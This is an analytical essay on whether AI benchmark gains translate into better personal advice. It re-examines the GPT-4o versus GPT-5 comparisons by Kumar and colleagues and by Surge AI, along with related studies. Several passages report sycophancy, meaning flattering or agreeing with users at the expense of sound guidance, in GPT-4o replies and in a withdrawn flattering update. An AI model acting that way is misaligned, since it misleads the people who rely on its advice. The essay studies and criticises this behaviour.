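# Do Gains on AI Benchmarks Lead to Better Advice?

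## What do benchmarks measure, and what makes advice good?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce replies word by word. Developers and researchers compare these models mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks test mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But people often ask chatbots for advice about things like a sore knee, a debt, a partner or a job. Benchmark scores have risen steeply, and whether the advice has also improved depends partly on what the scores measure and partly on what counts as good advice.

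### How much chatbot use is advice?

How much ChatGPT use counts as advice depends a good deal on the definition. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to sort about 1.1 million messages sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. About 29% fell under "practical guidance", meaning help tailored to the user. That category is broader than advice because it includes tutoring (10.2% of all messages) and brainstorming. General how-to advice made up 8.5% of all messages. Relationships and personal reflection, a separate category, made up only 1.9%. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is around 50 million a day.

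OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still places practical guidance among the leading uses of ChatGPT, which by then had more than a billion users, but gives no new percentage. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses a stricter definition and counts only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do. About 6% of the conversations sampled from March and April 2026 met this definition. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

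Surveys count people instead of messages, and their figures are higher. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots, about 20% said they use them for medical advice, and 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June survey, reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

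### Four kinds of benchmark

The most common kind of benchmark has an answer key. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model gives a final answer and a program compares it with the stored one.

Other benchmarks test the model as an agent, which takes many steps on its own with software tools, and a program then checks the result. In SWE-Bench Pro, the model must repair or extend existing software, and the grader runs tests on the changed code. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds strongly to some abilities and weakly to others. SWE-Bench Pro responds mainly to the ability to code as an agent, and a little to mathematical ability.

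When a task has many acceptable answers, graders can use a rubric, a list of written criteria that each carry points. HealthBench, an example close to advice, uses criteria that doctors wrote for conversations about health. The grader is often itself a language model, called an AI judge.

Leaderboards based on human votes don't set criteria for what makes a reply good. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models using many of these votes.

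A question about whether to leave a job could appear on Chatbot Arena or in a rubric test. It fits badly into the other two kinds of benchmark because nobody can write an answer key or a checking program that would settle whether the reply was right.

### One number for many tests

A composite index combines many benchmark scores into one number. The research group Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and likens it to an IQ test. A 2026 version combines 41 benchmarks.

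The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which fixes how sharply scores climb as capability passes difficulty. Then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, and sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch's worked example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has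 a slope of 0.21, so the same ten-point increase raises the expected score from 25% to 72%.

One number can summarize a model's results across many benchmarks only because those results tend to rise and fall together. Models that do well in mathematics, for example, mostly do well in programming too. The pattern also holds outside Epoch's selection of tests. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler scale of the same type to a different mix of agent benchmarks and ranks 74 models in a similar order to Epoch's, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order).

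*Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five groups of benchmarks behind the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge, and writing. Advice is not among them, so it may or may not improve as index scores rise. Epoch also leaves out leaderboards that rate models by head-to-head contests, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. It warns that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, in which case the index overstates what the model can do.

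### What training rewards

Two models with the same index value can answer a worried person quite differently, and training is a likely reason. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and post-training then shapes how it answers people. The training target in post-training is whatever the developer rewards the model for. The developer can have the model imitate ideal answers, or reward it when its answer matches one known to be correct. Another common target is the score from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human choices between answers. Developers can also use written criteria. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems will probably raise scores on mathematics benchmarks quite directly, but its effect on a reply about leaving a job is much less obvious.

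### Four rungs of advice quality

Advice quality means how good a recommendation is for the person who asked. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, which can be ordered by how closely they relate to that person's life.

1. Rater opinion is what people think of a reply when they read it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others mark replies from 1 to 7 on six statements, for instance that the reply was likely to be effective, or that it seemed more concerned with pleasing than with objective guidance. The authors call these raters experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply.
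2. Expert criteria are what specialists find in a reply when they hold it against professional standards.
3. The decision is what the person chooses to do after reading it.
4. The outcome is what happens afterwards, to their health or bank balance or state of mind.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are miserable at work and thinking of quitting. The chatbot replies warmly that life is short and leaving sounds right. The person is pleased, and a rater might be too. A careers adviser would mark the reply down because it leaves out savings, notice periods, and whether the problem is the job or one particular manager. Anthropic uses nearly the same reply, agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan is the right call, as an example of sycophancy, which means pleasing or agreeing with the user at the expense of sound guidance.

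Suppose a tired person asks a chatbot whether to quit their job, and a careers adviser would give its reply nearly full marks. The reply is nine hundred words long and covers savings, insurance, references and the local job market. The person skims it and resigns on Friday, as they had already planned. The reply does very well on expert criteria but has no effect on the decision.

A third reply might be short, ask two good questions, and persuade the person to stay until they have another offer in hand. That is a sound decision given what anyone knew at the time. But if the new employer later goes bankrupt, the person could end up worse off than a colleague who quit on a whim. Because outcomes depend partly on luck, a single case is very weak evidence of whether the advice was good. A researcher needs many people, and a comparison group who got no advice or got it elsewhere.

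*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Under criteria written by licensed professionals, only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the researchers' filter blocked those. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advised group said they had followed the advice, but the group's well-being was no better than the control group's. That result could not have been predicted from the harm ratings, though it is weaker evidence against the advice than it may look, because avoiding harm is a minimal standard and general well-being is an imprecise measure of a single conversation's effect.

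### Why advice is hard to score

Requests for advice, unlike most exam questions, seldom contain everything needed to answer them. Someone who wants to leave a job may not mention their savings because they do not realise that savings matter. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a similar problem in a trial where nearly 1,300 people had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek help. Participants often did not know what to tell the model. A reply can also be accurate in general but wrong for the person's situation. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* makes this point about stalking, fraud and domestic violence, where standard security tips may not address the actual threat.

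Even when all the facts are known, one person may want security while another in an identical job wants more time with their children. Any scoring key would have to choose a goal for them. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) observe in *TuringAdvice* that real requests for advice rarely have a universally correct answer, only a loose aim that many different replies might serve.

Advice is also hard to judge because its results can take so long to appear. Someone who resigns may not know for a year whether it was wise, if they ever do, and by then the developer has replaced the model. Companies hold enormous numbers of conversations, but each transcript ends when the person closes the window. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see how people acted on Claude's guidance, or whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

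People who study advice often settle for rater opinion, which is quick and cheap to collect. It also tends to be favourable. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, nearly all users of chatbots for health information found the information at least somewhat helpful, but this doesn't show whether it was correct or whether they made sensible use of it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long ago, when they tried to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. For each one, they identified the phenomenon it was meant to capture, the task that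 stood in for the phenomenon, the metric that scored the task, and the claim that the benchmark's makers based on the result. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

These parts were often only loosely linked. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, and only 13% used any human ratings. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some reported differences between models may be noise. A task can also narrow the claim a benchmark supports in ways that are easy to miss. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on them would not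 predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review stops at 2024. Its percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when second reviewers re-coded 46 of the papers.

A score on competition mathematics may not carry over to the same mathematics with bigger numbers, so nobody should assume that it carries over to a question about leaving a job. The benchmark may still have high validity for mathematics while being poor evidence about advice, because validity is a property of the claim that someone makes from the score.

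*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that date from the 1950s. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The success of Epoch's index shows that scores on its component benchmarks largely correlate. Finding out whether the quality of advice correlates with them too requires measuring it separately across many models and comparing the results.

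### TuringAdvice, an early test of advice itself

Zellers and colleagues tried to measure advice directly two years before ChatGPT appeared. They distrusted multiple-choice tests because of a limit from information theory. Whatever a model extracts from a question can carry no more information about the correct answer than the answer's entropy, which is at most two bits when there are four options. A model can therefore score well by learning a few shallow patterns, and nothing in the task pushes it to learn more.

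TuringAdvice used 200 real requests for advice, on subjects from love to legal trouble, that had been posted on Reddit within the previous two weeks. For each request, paid online workers compared a model's advice with the reply that Reddit users had voted highest, without knowing which was which, and chose the more helpful one. A model as good as the top-voted human replies would have won 50% of the time. The test measures the opinions of these workers, who were not the people who had asked for advice. The researchers decided against posting machine-written replies on Reddit because someone might have acted on them.

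The best model, T5, won 14.5% of its comparisons. It has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers had trained it further on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, won 4.0%, no more than a crude program that copied the top reply to the most similar old post. The second-best human reply won 41%.

T5, which was trained on advice, beat the far larger GPT-3, but the comparison was uneven. GPT-3 had no such training because OpenAI had not released it for that purpose, and the posts were too long to leave room for worked examples in the prompt. Training on advice was also not enough by itself. Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training as T5, won only 4.5% of the time.

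At the time, T5 led GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and scored above humans on GLUE. Yet it misread a short post from a student who panicked at the sight of dead animals and asked how to get out of a school dissection. T5 responded as though the student wanted the teacher to do the project.

Those scores are now out of date. Five years later, Kumar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Reddit posts about self-discipline, and their raters placed two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, above the top-voted human replies.

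## Did GPT-4o really give better advice than GPT-5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with far higher benchmark scores than its earlier chat models. GPT-5 correctly answered 94.6% of the questions on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-4.1, which came out between GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored 46.4%. Yet Kumar and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure of advice except sycophancy, and they take this as a sign that benchmark gains need not improve advice.

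The paper's statistics provide only weak evidence that GPT-4o gave better advice than GPT-5. But raters also seem to have judged GPT-5's advice little or no better than GPT-4o's, despite GPT-5's large lead on benchmarks.

### The protest behind the comparison

OpenAI began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on the day it released GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). People who reopened old GPT-4o conversations were switched to GPT-5. Many users were furious. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who had treated the lost models as therapists and friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users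 could choose it again.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts about GPT-4o from that week on the social network X. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion. People who write such posts are not typical users, and they can miss a model without having had good advice from it. But the protest raised the possibility that GPT-5 was worse at something that benchmarks don't measure. Kumar and colleagues say they included GPT-4o for this reason, to find out whether the differences that users reported affected the quality of advice.

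### How the raters compared them

The posts came from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum with more than two million subscribers where people ask for help with self-discipline. Kumar and colleagues collected the top 1,000 requests for advice from April 2022 to April 2024. They removed posts that involved a crisis or self-harm or lacked usable comments, then drew 50 at random from the remaining 300. For each post, they took the comment with the most votes and a second comment at the 90th percentile of votes. They then had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write one reply to every post, under the same instructions to sound like an ordinary Reddit commenter.

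The 161 raters came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All reported working in jobs that involve giving advice. Each read two of the 50 posts. For each post they saw the four replies one at a time, in random order and without labels, and scored each from 1 to 7 on these six statements:

- the reply was likely to be effective
- it was clear and dealt with the problem thoroughly
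- it was supportive and respectful
- it was tailored to the person
- it seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with objective guidance
- they would seek advice from this commenter again

The raters then ranked the four replies twice, once by overall quality and once by which would do the most good in the long run. Finally, they marked the replies they believed a machine had written. Most took about 21 minutes, and they received $3.

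Kumar and colleagues turned the rankings into a "probability of superiority", the share of pairings that a source wins. Suppose a rater puts GPT-4o first for one post and third for the other. It beats all three rivals on the first post and one on the second, which makes four wins in six pairings, so this rater's figure for GPT-4o is 4/6, or 0.67. A source no better than its rivals would average 0.5. Two of the three rivals each time are Reddit comments, so the figure measures how a model ranks among all four replies, not how often GPT-4o beats GPT-5.

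### What the statistics support

The t in the table below compares the two models. It is the gap between their figures for each rater, averaged across raters and divided by the standard error of that average, which is roughly how much the average would vary from one group of raters to another. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

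| Measure | Result | Test of GPT-4o against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five favourable rating items | GPT-4o slightly higher on each | None printed |
| Pleasing over objective guidance | GPT-4o slightly worse | None printed |
| Ranking, best overall | About equal | t = −0.46, p = 0.65 |
| Ranking, long-term benefit | GPT-4o higher | t = 1.78, p = 0.08 |
| Taken for machine-written | GPT-4o more often | t = 2.03, p < 0.05 |

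The abstract's claim that GPT-4o won on all metrics but one rests on the first two rows. Kumar and colleagues preregistered a test of GPT-4o against GPT-5 on the ratings, but they don't report the result and show the averages only in a chart. The five small leads in the same direction are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a rater who likes a reply will tend to rate it higher on everything.

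GPT-4o's lead shrinks or disappears in the rankings, which forced raters to choose. The minus sign on "best overall" suggests that GPT-5 was slightly ahead. GPT-4o did better on long-term benefit, but not by enough to rule out chance. The paper also makes no adjustment for running several tests, though each extra test raises the chance that at least one will look impressive by luck. Doubling the p-value to allow for just the two rankings raises it from 0.08 to 0.16.

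The real uncertainty is probably a little larger still, because the test treats the raters' opinions as independent. The 161 raters made 322 readings of only 50 posts, so about six of them read each reply. If GPT-4o happened to write an unusually good reply to one post, about six raters would have favored it for the same reason.

The long-term gap was also small. Kumar and colleagues don't report how far apart raters tended to place the two models, which affects the standard error, but under reasonable assumptions a t of 1.78 from 161 raters means a gap of between 0.03 and 0.06. For a typical rater, that is between a fifth and just over a third of one extra win in six.

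The only statistically significant difference reported between the two models is that raters more often thought GPT-4o's replies were written by AI. Suspecting AI had no obvious effect on their preferences, since they preferred both models' replies to the human comments even though they marked them as AI far more often. But it means that removing the labels hid the source less well than one would like.

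These results don't show that the two models were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the long-term result (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) only just includes zero. It is consistent with a fair-sized lead for GPT-4o, but at most a very small one for GPT-5. This is surprising if you expected, from GPT-5's benchmark scores, that these raters would find it a clearly better adviser on this forum.

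The advantage of both models over the Reddit comments was much firmer. Because the models might have seen the old threads in training, *Do Gains on AI Benchmarks Lead to Better Advice?* also reports a check on 20 posts from November 2025, with three raters. GPT-4o averaged 5.98 out of 7 for likely effectiveness, compared with 4.73 for the top-voted comments. It also averaged higher on the sycophancy item, at 5.03 compared with 3.45. The check did not include GPT-5, so the comparison between the two models still rests on the original 50 posts.

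### What changed with the ranking question

Raters showed no clear preference between the models when asked which reply was best overall, but leaned towards GPT-4o when asked about the long run. Kumar and colleagues emphasize this change, though they did not test the change itself. As a rough test, GPT-4o's lead moved from −0.46 to 1.78 standard errors, a change of 2.24. If each rater's two answers were uncorrelated, the change would have a t of about 1.6, which is weak evidence. If the answers correlated at 0.5, which seems plausible when the same person ranks the same four replies twice, the t would be about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.03. Both estimates assume that the two rankings varied by similar amounts. So the evidence that the question affected raters' preferences may be stronger than the evidence that either model was better.

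A second study found a similar effect. The authors picked 25 of the original 50 posts on which raters had left plenty of comments about what they would change. For each post, they had GPT-5 edit both the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply in two ways. In one, GPT-5 looked for what was missing and added it, and in the other, it made only the changes that the first study's raters had asked for. A new group of 49 raters then judged the four edited replies.

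The Reddit comments that GPT-5 had edited freely came first on "best overall", followed by the freely edited GPT-4o replies. On long-term benefit, both kinds of edited GPT-4o replies came ahead of the edited Reddit comments. The Reddit comments edited to raters' requests came last on both measures. Kumar and colleagues report no significance tests for these rankings and had only 49 raters, so the exact order may not replicate.

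GPT-5's free edits may also have won partly because they were longer. They averaged 316.6 words, compared with 112.6 for the original Reddit comments and 119.8 for the other method, whose instructions kept the comments close to their original length. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the same long replies fell to third place when the raters thought about the long run.

"Do Gains on AI Benchmarks Lead to Better Advice?" argues that if people choose differently between answers depending on how the question is worded, the wording becomes part of what a reward model learns. A model trained on "which is better?" could then give different advice from one trained on "which will help more in a year?". The paper also suggests that pursuing higher overall benchmark scores could make advice worse.

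Both studies give some support to the claim about wording, but much less to the claim about benchmarks and training, because nobody in either study trained a model on one question or the other. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in age, size, training data and much else, so we can't tell which differences mattered by comparing the finished products. A rater's guess about the long run is also an opinion formed while reading. It may be more thoughtful, but no one checked whether the person who wrote the post was more disciplined a month later.

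### Settings, length and format

The two models received the same instructions but ran under different settings. Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so it did a lot of hidden reasoning before it answered, and at low verbosity, which shortens the answer. The default for both settings is medium. GPT-4o has neither setting. They ran it at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) every time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes low verbosity as terse, with minimal prose. In its example, the smaller GPT-5 mini used 560 tokens to produce a poem at low verbosity, 849 at medium and 1,288 at high.

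A terse reply could easily lose marks on clarity and thoroughness, and perhaps on supportiveness. Whether that happened here depends on the length of GPT-5's replies, which the authors don't report. For GPT-4o, they give an average of 190.6 words, but only for the 25 posts in the second study. GPT-5 may not have been brief, since it nearly tripled the length of the Reddit comments when it edited them at the same low verbosity setting, despite instructions to match their length.

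The format of the replies raises a similar doubt. The instructions asked for a natural, succinct comment and forbade bullet points. When an unemployed 31-year-old who was fit, with some savings and few friends, asked how to fix their life, GPT-4o replied with a numbered list of five items with bold headings, running from small goals to professional help. Numbered items aren't strictly bullet points, but few people would call the reply a natural Reddit comment. The top human reply was a single line suggesting that the poster become a fitness instructor. It isn't clear how common the lists were, because another of GPT-4o's printed replies, to a 22-year-old who could not fit everything into the day, uses ordinary paragraphs.

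GPT-5 may have been rated lower because it followed the instructions more strictly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 69.6% on Scale MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, and that GPT-4.1 scored 46.2%. A model that writes three paragraphs as instructed could look less thorough than one that ignores the request and writes five sections with headings. This is a guess, but anyone with the 50 pairs of replies could check it in an afternoon by counting words and lists.

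Both models also had instructions to avoid phrases such as "I hear you", which imply that the writer knows what the person feels. The rule is sensible for a Reddit comment, but it may have suppressed some of the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers missed. If it did, the study provides rather little evidence about the difference that started the protest.

The choice of forum also matters, because a post about procrastination doesn't call for much of what AIME tests. GPT-5's extra ability might show up on a question about a complicated tax bill or two medicines that interact badly. The raters in the November 2025 check also gave GPT-4o between 5.92 and 6.57 out of 7 on the five favourable items, which leaves a better adviser little room to score higher. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to subjects such as careers and relationships, and that they measured how good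 the advice seemed, not what effect it had. Each rater judged single replies, so neither model could ask a follow-up question.

### Surge AI's blinded test

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran its own comparison after the protest. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations. In each one, the evaluator wrote a message on a topic such as sensitive life advice, venting or casual chat, and both models replied under the randomly assigned names "Model A" and "Model B". The evaluators spent 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation. They labelled each reply for problems with things like length, tone and sycophancy, explained their labels in writing, and said which reply was better overall.

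They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called 9% a tie. Surge AI describes this as a slight preference in one place and a clear one in another. Slight is more accurate. Out of 850 conversations, 48% is 408 and 43% is about 365, which leaves 773 with a winner. If a fair coin had decided each of those, GPT-4o would have won 386.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.9 (half the square root of 773). Its 408 wins are about 1.5 standard deviations above that average. A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 13% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.13).

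The published percentages are rounded, but even the rounding most favorable to GPT-4o gives a p-value of about 0.08. The calculation also treats every conversation as independent. With 850 conversations and 490 evaluators, many people must have judged more than one, and someone who dislikes emojis will dislike them every time. The result is therefore probably a little less certain than calculated.

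The difference in sycophancy was much clearer. Evaluators found at least some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies (about 77) and 2% of GPT-5's (about 17), a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. One evaluator had written about a run of failed dates. GPT-4o mentioned that the evaluator might need to change something, but mostly offered reassurance, such as "you're worthy of love, just as you are". GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback and checking whether conversations were balanced. The evaluator preferred GPT-5's reply, and Surge AI calls GPT-4o's terrible advice.

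Another evaluator acknowledged that GPT-5 had given plenty of useful, well-organised advice, but felt that it had missed the vulnerability behind the message, and compared GPT-4o to a friend. Evaluators who wanted to vent often marked both models down for offering solutions. Evaluators credited GPT-5 with inviting people to continue, although its offers of further help tended to be formulaic. They found more than half of each model's replies robotic, GPT-5's more often than GPT-4o's.

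So the 48% and 43% mix at least two judgements, whether the advice was good and whether the model was pleasant to talk to. Because the evaluators wrote the messages themselves, they knew what they wanted from a reply better than a stranger reading a Reddit post could. But they were doing a paid task, and Surge AI gives no separate result for the conversations that asked for advice. The company paid for the study itself, without a developer's involvement, but it sells data for improving models' personalities, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that they need more work.

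A small survey suggests that the two judgements can differ. Kumar and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates to imagine taking a personal problem to a chatbot, and to rank a structured coach, a warm friend and an ordinary product such as ChatGPT. At every level of trust in AI, only a minority of students ranked the coach first. Yet the researchers think the models in their other two studies were good at structured, coach-like guidance.

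### Two versions of each model

Both comparisons lean slightly towards GPT-4o, but they shouldn't be added together because they tested different models. Kumar and colleagues used "gpt-5" and "gpt-4o" from OpenAI's API, the service programmers use to send text to a model. Surge AI used "gpt-5-chat-latest" and "chatgpt-4o-latest".

GPT-5 has reasoning and non-reasoning versions. According to OpenAI, "gpt-5" in the API is the version that reasons before it answers, while "gpt-5-chat-latest" is the non-reasoning model from ChatGPT, which used a router to choose between the two kinds. The impressive AIME results came from the reasoning version at high effort, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues tested. Surge AI tested a different model from the one that got those scores, so its result is less relevant to benchmark gains than it may seem.

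The GPT-4o in ChatGPT differed from the API's "gpt-4o" because of later training. A 2025 reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* states that "gpt-4o" pointed to a version from August 2024, while "chatgpt-4o-latest" was the current model in ChatGPT. The model reseller OpenRouter's *OpenAI* page adds that the ChatGPT version had extra training on human feedback. In March 2025, Willison (2025) warned developers that the ChatGPT version tended to change without warning, and a month later OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model too flattering.

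So unless OpenAI had pointed the name to a different version by August 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested a year-old GPT-4o, not the one people were protesting about. According to The Hans India, fans of GPT-4o thought that the basic API model compared poorly with the chattier one they knew from ChatGPT.

Both models differed between the studies, so pooling the numbers to get a smaller p-value would not make sense. Across the studies, GPT-4o had a small lead that could be due to chance, and it was more sycophantic. The evidence for the sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for the lead, at least in the ChatGPT versions, and the sycophancy counts against GPT-4o as an adviser even if some people enjoyed it.

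### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said it had restored GPT-4o for people who liked its warmth or needed time to move their creative work. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

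Supporters disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that free users could not select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report from October 2026. By then a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, and some campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that others could run it.

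VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that OpenAI had scheduled the end of API access to "chatgpt-4o-latest" for 16 February 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat Surge AI's test with the same models. The plain "gpt-4o" is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Until then, researchers could still generate new replies from it and a newer model at matched lengths and settings, and have raters compare them.

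## Do other comparisons show newer models giving worse advice?

Other comparisons mostly don't show newer models giving worse advice. Five other studies compare older and newer models in conversations where someone wants help or comfort. The one large decline was from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, in the narrow skill of holding back advice from a person who only wants to be heard. GPT-5.4 recovered most of that loss. In two of the studies, newer models did much better than GPT-4o. But four of the five studies relied on AI judges, and most scored emotional support, which only partly overlaps with advice.

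### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in scripted conversations

The earliest apparent decline is between GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4o. It comes from UPHELD, a benchmark that Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, built at the freelancing company Upwork. Professional writers composed hundreds of conversations between a user and an assistant, on matters like choosing a university major, planning a trip or cancelling a subscription. At each point in a conversation, the researchers hid the next human-written turn and had several models write their own. Five annotators then compared each model's turn with the writer's, without knowing where either came from, and gave three scores:

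- content, from 1 to 5, for how far the two turns gave the same information
- style, at 1, 3 or 5, for whether the same person seemed to be speaking
- reasonableness, at 1 or 5, for whether the model's turn was a sensible way to continue

Subasic and colleagues were surprised to find that annotators tended to prefer GPT-3.5's turns to GPT-4o's. To find out why, they took 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed and asked evaluators how each differed from the writer's version. The evaluators described GPT-4o as wordier and less engaging.

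"Prefer" is too strong a word for this result, because no annotator compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o directly, and two of the three scores measure how closely a model resembles a scriptwriter. Annotators could give a content score of at most 3 to any turn that was wordier or more detailed than the writer's, even if it included everything the writer had said and the additions were relevant. Excessive wordiness was also enough for a turn to count as unreasonable. Under these rules, a model that tended to explain things would have lost marks even if the person asking would have welcomed the explanation.

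The writers' turns are not always good advice, either. In one example, a user who caught their fiancé cheating asks how anything can have meaning. The writer agrees that life is meaningless and asks whether the user could make amends and try again. The alternative reply says that it's normal to question the meaning of life after such a loss, and offers support. Most people would probably prefer the alternative, but an annotator gave it 3 out of 5 for both content and style. In another example, about buying a truck, the writer names a best-selling model and asks whether the user has test-driven one. The alternative asks about budget, passengers and what the truck is for, and received the lowest possible score on all three scales.

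Reasonableness is the score closest to advice quality, and it differed little between models, all of which scored well above 80%. On content and style, GPT-5 was among the best models tested, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were both in the weaker group. UPHELD therefore doesn't support the idea that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. A Llama model from 2024 caught up with GPT-5 after the researchers trained it further on other UPHELD conversations, which raised its content and style scores by about 40%. This suggests that the scores depend a good deal on whether a model has learned to write like the people who wrote the UPHELD responses.

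### Advice that nobody asked for

The best evidence of a decline concerns GPT-5. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. Each model held short conversations with a simulated user about troubles such as grief, loneliness or a difficult relationship. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored nine qualities from 1 to 10. One quality, "advice restraint", is whether the model avoids rushing to advise when the user wants to be heard.

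Advice restraint fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.67 to 3.17. The researchers made 26 comparisons between successive generations of a model family, and no other comparison showed a drop of more than half a point. The change was hard to see in the average across all nine qualities, which fell by only 0.32, partly because GPT-5 was better at recalling what the user had said earlier. By a cruder count based on the wording of replies, GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1.

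The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It averaged 1.77 points when the researchers changed which model played the user. The choice of judge also matters. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect the user's feelings and to advise only if asked. Its advice restraint rose by 3.46 points on Claude's scores, to above GPT-4.1's usual level, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 points when GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 judged the same conversations. Claude had given GPT-5's ordinary replies unusually low scores. The 2.44-point drop also depends on Claude's scores, so it might well be smaller with other judges.

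In the second experiment, one added instruction restored the behaviour, which indicates that GPT-5 could still listen but tried to solve the problem by default. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that training for helpfulness went too far. They had also suspected that reasoning was a cause, because three reasoning models scored about two points or more below ordinary chat models from the same developers. They then tested each of 11 models with reasoning on and off. None did significantly worse with it on, and three improved, so the researchers withdrew the claim.

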